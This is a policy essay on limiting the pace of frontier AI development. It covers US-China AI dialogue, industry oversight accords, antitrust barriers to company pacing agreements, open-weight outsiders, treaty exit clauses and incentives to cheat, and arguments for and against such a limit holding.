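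During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the United States and China established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House and Chinese State Council statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except for the American use of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for the technology. By mid-November neither government had announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

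A communication channel can come shortly before a real limit. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty less than two months later. But they had already been negotiating over nuclear tests for years, and no comparable negotiation over AI growth is under way.

American officials favour some cooperation but oppose anything that might make the country lose its lead. In September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails for that reason, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A few days after the visit he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Bessent was more positive before the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen and said he expected the two countries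 to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

At Shenzhen, Trump opposed global AI rules and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That promise restricts how armed forces use AI but doesn't limit how fast either country builds it.

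Chinese official sources support cooperation in general terms. *Urgent* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua's announcement of the September agreement, describes an exchange of views on risks and benefits. According to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026), Xi said during the visit that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. None of these statements mentions a limit on compute or capability.

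China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 is a better guide to the terms China might accept. In it, China declares that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, and opposes technological monopolies and barriers to the AI supply chain. Those principles would make it awkward for China to accept a five-to-one ratio, and it would probably ask for a common ceiling and an end to export controls. Pakistan objected on similar grounds to a ban on producing new bomb material, because the ban would have left India's larger stock in place.

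### Agreements among companies

AI companies face the same problem as the two governments, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the *Pacing the Frontier* open letter, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. People can support developing these tools even if they disagree about when to slow down or by how much.

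The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind also favoured a slower pace at the 2026 World Economic Forum, but both doubted that an international agreement was feasible, Finke reports. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* points out that getting every frontier developer to agree would be difficult. Sam Altman has described to OpenAI's staff three proposals that the industry has discussed.

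The agreement that companies did sign contains no growth limit. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of oversight:

- internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
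- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding and the text leaves open the possibility of later legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The auditors and board committees could later help enforce a growth limit, but a company can triple its speed and still comply fully with the accord.

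Companies may also break the law if they agree on a limit among themselves. The US Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions alone are not a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable.

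European law can also apply to agreements that slow technical progress. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies could argue that their agreement, unlike the carmakers', would protect the public. Their lawyers would still worry that it was illegal, and if it was, courts would not enforce it against a company that broke it.

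Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Congress could exempt a pacing agreement from competition law, or a regulator could make an agreement unnecessary by imposing the same limit on each company. The Defense Production Act also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements that give companies a defence against antitrust claims. A company can always slow down on its own, as Anthropic has done with its 14-day wait, but it can also reverse that decision.

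### Developers outside the deal

A limit on a few American companies would not cover Chinese developers or anyone who builds on *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters are available to download. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them. Other developers can keep training the model, and no single company can count how many do.

Suppose outsiders are seven months behind the leading companies, which gain 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index. The gap is then about nine points. If a limit holds the leading companies to 7 points a year, and outsiders continue at the 13.3 points a year that Ivanov measured for the best open models, the outsiders will catch up in about a year and a half. A limit that lasts longer would have to cover them too.

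Developers outside the agreement might slow down too, because the leading companies would be producing weaker models for them to distil. The limit would also give the leaders more reason to keep their best models private. But an outsider with its own chips and researchers could overtake them, as Brazil overtook Argentina and Chile after those two signed their naval pact. The most troublesome outsider is therefore a developer with a large data centre, because few can afford to train a model much better than the old ones anyone can download.

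### Starting at home

The AI Futures Project would prefer an international agreement but argues that the United States should not wait for one. A domestic limit needs only one government's consent, and experience with it would help negotiators design an international version. China might follow, since it also wants AI development to be safe.

The group thinks the United States could slow down for a limited period without losing its lead. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely. The United States could watch China's progress and speed up again if it was about to lose its lead.

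If China would need twelve months to close a six-month gap, it is moving at about half the American speed when it has no new American models to copy. The United States could then slow to half its present speed and stay ahead as long as China did not speed up. But the group's estimates of the current lead range from four to eight months, so the safe speed could be anywhere from a third to two thirds of the present speed. A Chinese breakthrough in using AI for research would make the calculation useless.

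American companies also cannot yet protect their models from theft by foreign intelligence agencies, so if they race ahead, China may soon obtain the results. The group therefore thinks that a slowdown combined with better security might give the United States a larger lead at dangerous levels of capability. This supports better security more than it supports a slowdown, because companies could try to improve security quickly while still developing AI at full speed.

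The group admits that a domestic limit would probably gain no more than about a year, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. A year helps only if companies and governments use it well. A slowdown that starts too early might also use up the lead before the most dangerous period.

### Who should set the pace

Some critics accept that AI should develop more slowly but do not want AI companies to decide how. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei is sincere but observes that Anthropic is winning the race and would benefit from each part of his plan. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking the company public.

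A leading company's self-interest is a good reason to examine the form of a limit it supports, though it does not show that the limit is a bad idea. Equal percentage growth would protect Anthropic's position, while a common ceiling would allow smaller companies to catch up. Anthropic's support would be more convincing if it accepted terms that reduced its lead.

Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators can restrain a company that invites them in. Amodei compares these evaluators to bank supervisors, but banks accept supervisors only because governments require it. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators who earn much less may hope to be hired by the company they are evaluating. Karpf compares the arrangement to the one between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited it and failed to stop its fraud.

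METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about its early warning threshold, which is evidence against the stronger version of this charge. That disagreement does not answer SE Gyges, a writer quoted by Karpf, who objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A law could give evaluators a right of access and make their pay independent of the company's goodwill. The government would then set the pace, but the companies would still lobby it and have most of the relevant expertise.

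### Ending the limit and leaving it

Parties would need to know how an AI limit would end before signing it. Finke studies this question for a ceiling on training compute signed by China and the NATO countries. Finke assumes that no signatory could shut down another's computers, so signatories would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

Finke surveys eight earlier agreements, including the Washington Naval Treaty, and none has a condition that ends it once it has achieved its purpose. Their terms for ending mostly deal with parties that want to leave early. Finke therefore looks for a *relaxation condition*, which would allow the ceiling to rise. It should reflect the real danger, be easy to verify, leave governments some independence and have worked before.

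No condition for ending the limit does all of this. A fixed date is easy to verify, but developers would prepare for it whether or not AI had become safe. The parties could require a period without serious AI incidents, but someone who wanted the limit to continue could cause an incident. Progress in safety research is the most accurate condition, but it is among the hardest to define.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement that creates an organization to propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties cannot agree on conditions by the end of the five years, they can extend the agreement for two years or let it end. This design is weak because a party can escape the limit by rejecting every proposal and refusing an extension. If the ceiling rose 50 percent a year while the uncontrolled trend was fivefold growth a year, the largest permitted run after five years would be about 1/400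 of the size the trend implied. Ending such a limit all at once could set off a very fast race.

A fixed end date also makes cheating more tempting as it approaches. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 1 unit a year to a party, while secret cheating is worth 4 units a year until the others discover it and the agreement collapses. With *T* years left and a detection lag of *d* years, a party gains by cheating if 4*d* > *T*. With five years left, the lag must exceed 15 months for cheating to be worthwhile, but with one year left, it need only exceed three months. A penalty of 1 unit would raise the one-year threshold to six months. The parties could avoid much of this problem by extending the agreement every year, so that several years always remained.

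Finke would let a party leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The table compares this with the notice periods in other agreements and shows how much training compute would increase during each period if it grew fivefold a year.

| Agreement | Notice | Use | Growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START (2010) | 3 months | None, but Russia suspended its participation | 1.5× |
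| Finke's proposal | 4 months | | 1.7× |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months | United States | 2.2× |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | 1 year | United States, twice | 5× |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | Japan | 25× |

Finke chose a four-month notice period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long. If a country outside the agreement began building one, the signatories could leave in time to stay ahead. But a signatory that quit could redirect existing chips as soon as the notice expired, so the others would prefer a longer warning. Finke would omit the exit clause if outsiders posed no threat, citing the relative success of the Washington treaty. But that treaty had an exit clause, which Japan used, so it is better evidence for a long notice period than for having no exit clause.

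Drafters could resolve this conflict with an escalator clause covering outsiders and a longer notice period for withdrawal. If an outsider trained a model above the ceiling, all signatories could move to the same higher ceiling for as long as the threat lasted. The clause should specify what counts as evidence of such training, including a refusal to allow inspection.

Penalties are harder to design for powerful states. The United States and China can both veto action against themselves in the UN Security Council, so the remaining penalties are trade sanctions and a matching buildup. Finke mentions proposals under which each country would hold digital keys to the other's AI chips and could stop the chips by withholding the keys. The AI Futures Project goes further in its plan for an international agreement, proposing "mutually assured compute destruction" so that neither side could exploit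 unused computers if the deal collapsed. These arrangements would make each country's promise much easier to believe, but they would also give its main rival the power to damage an important part of its economy.

### The case that a limit would fail

The United States is ahead in AI, and its president wants to stay ahead. China is behind, says it has an equal right to develop AI, and has its own chip industry to build. An equal percentage limit on growth would suit China only if it expected to fall further behind without one, and the United States would then have less reason to sign. A common ceiling would require the United States to give up a lead that it is spending heavily to keep.

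A signed agreement would also be fragile. Cheating on an AI limit might give a country a system that improves itself faster than anyone can respond, a far greater advantage than the few better ships it could gain by cheating on a naval treaty. Governments would therefore prepare for the agreement's collapse by stockpiling chips and hiding research, and each would notice the other's preparations. The compute needed for a dangerous violation would also fall every year as algorithms improved.

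Domestic politics would add to the problem. The companies that would have to slow down are among the largest investors in the American economy, and they could blame the limit for any Chinese success. The next president could withdraw, as Trump withdrew from the Iran agreement while inspectors were reporting that Iran complied. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the Chinese government was enforcing the limit against its own laboratories or helping them evade it.

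### The case that a limit could hold

A limit could hold even if the two countries that together have most of the world's AI computing power do not fully trust each other, because neither wants to lose control of its own systems. If both came to think that a race carried a serious risk of disaster, each could value a limit more than any likely change in their relative strength. A major accident could persuade them faster than any argument, and they could discuss it through the new incident channel.

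The first limit could also be modest. The 1972 launcher freeze held for years after it expired, partly because both superpowers kept other ways to improve their forces. A ceiling on the largest training runs would similarly leave both countries free to sell AI services, build data centres and improve their algorithms. Those freedoms would make the limit less effective, but easier to sign and less tempting to break.

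The United States could begin without a treaty. Congress could impose a limit on American companies, tighten it if China adopted a similar one, and relax it if China began to overtake. Neither government would have to rely on a promise about the distant future, because each could respond to what the other was doing. The plan would need good intelligence about Chinese models and an American lead large enough to allow for mistakes. The lead is probably large enough now for a trial of several months, but it may not stay so while American models are easy to steal.
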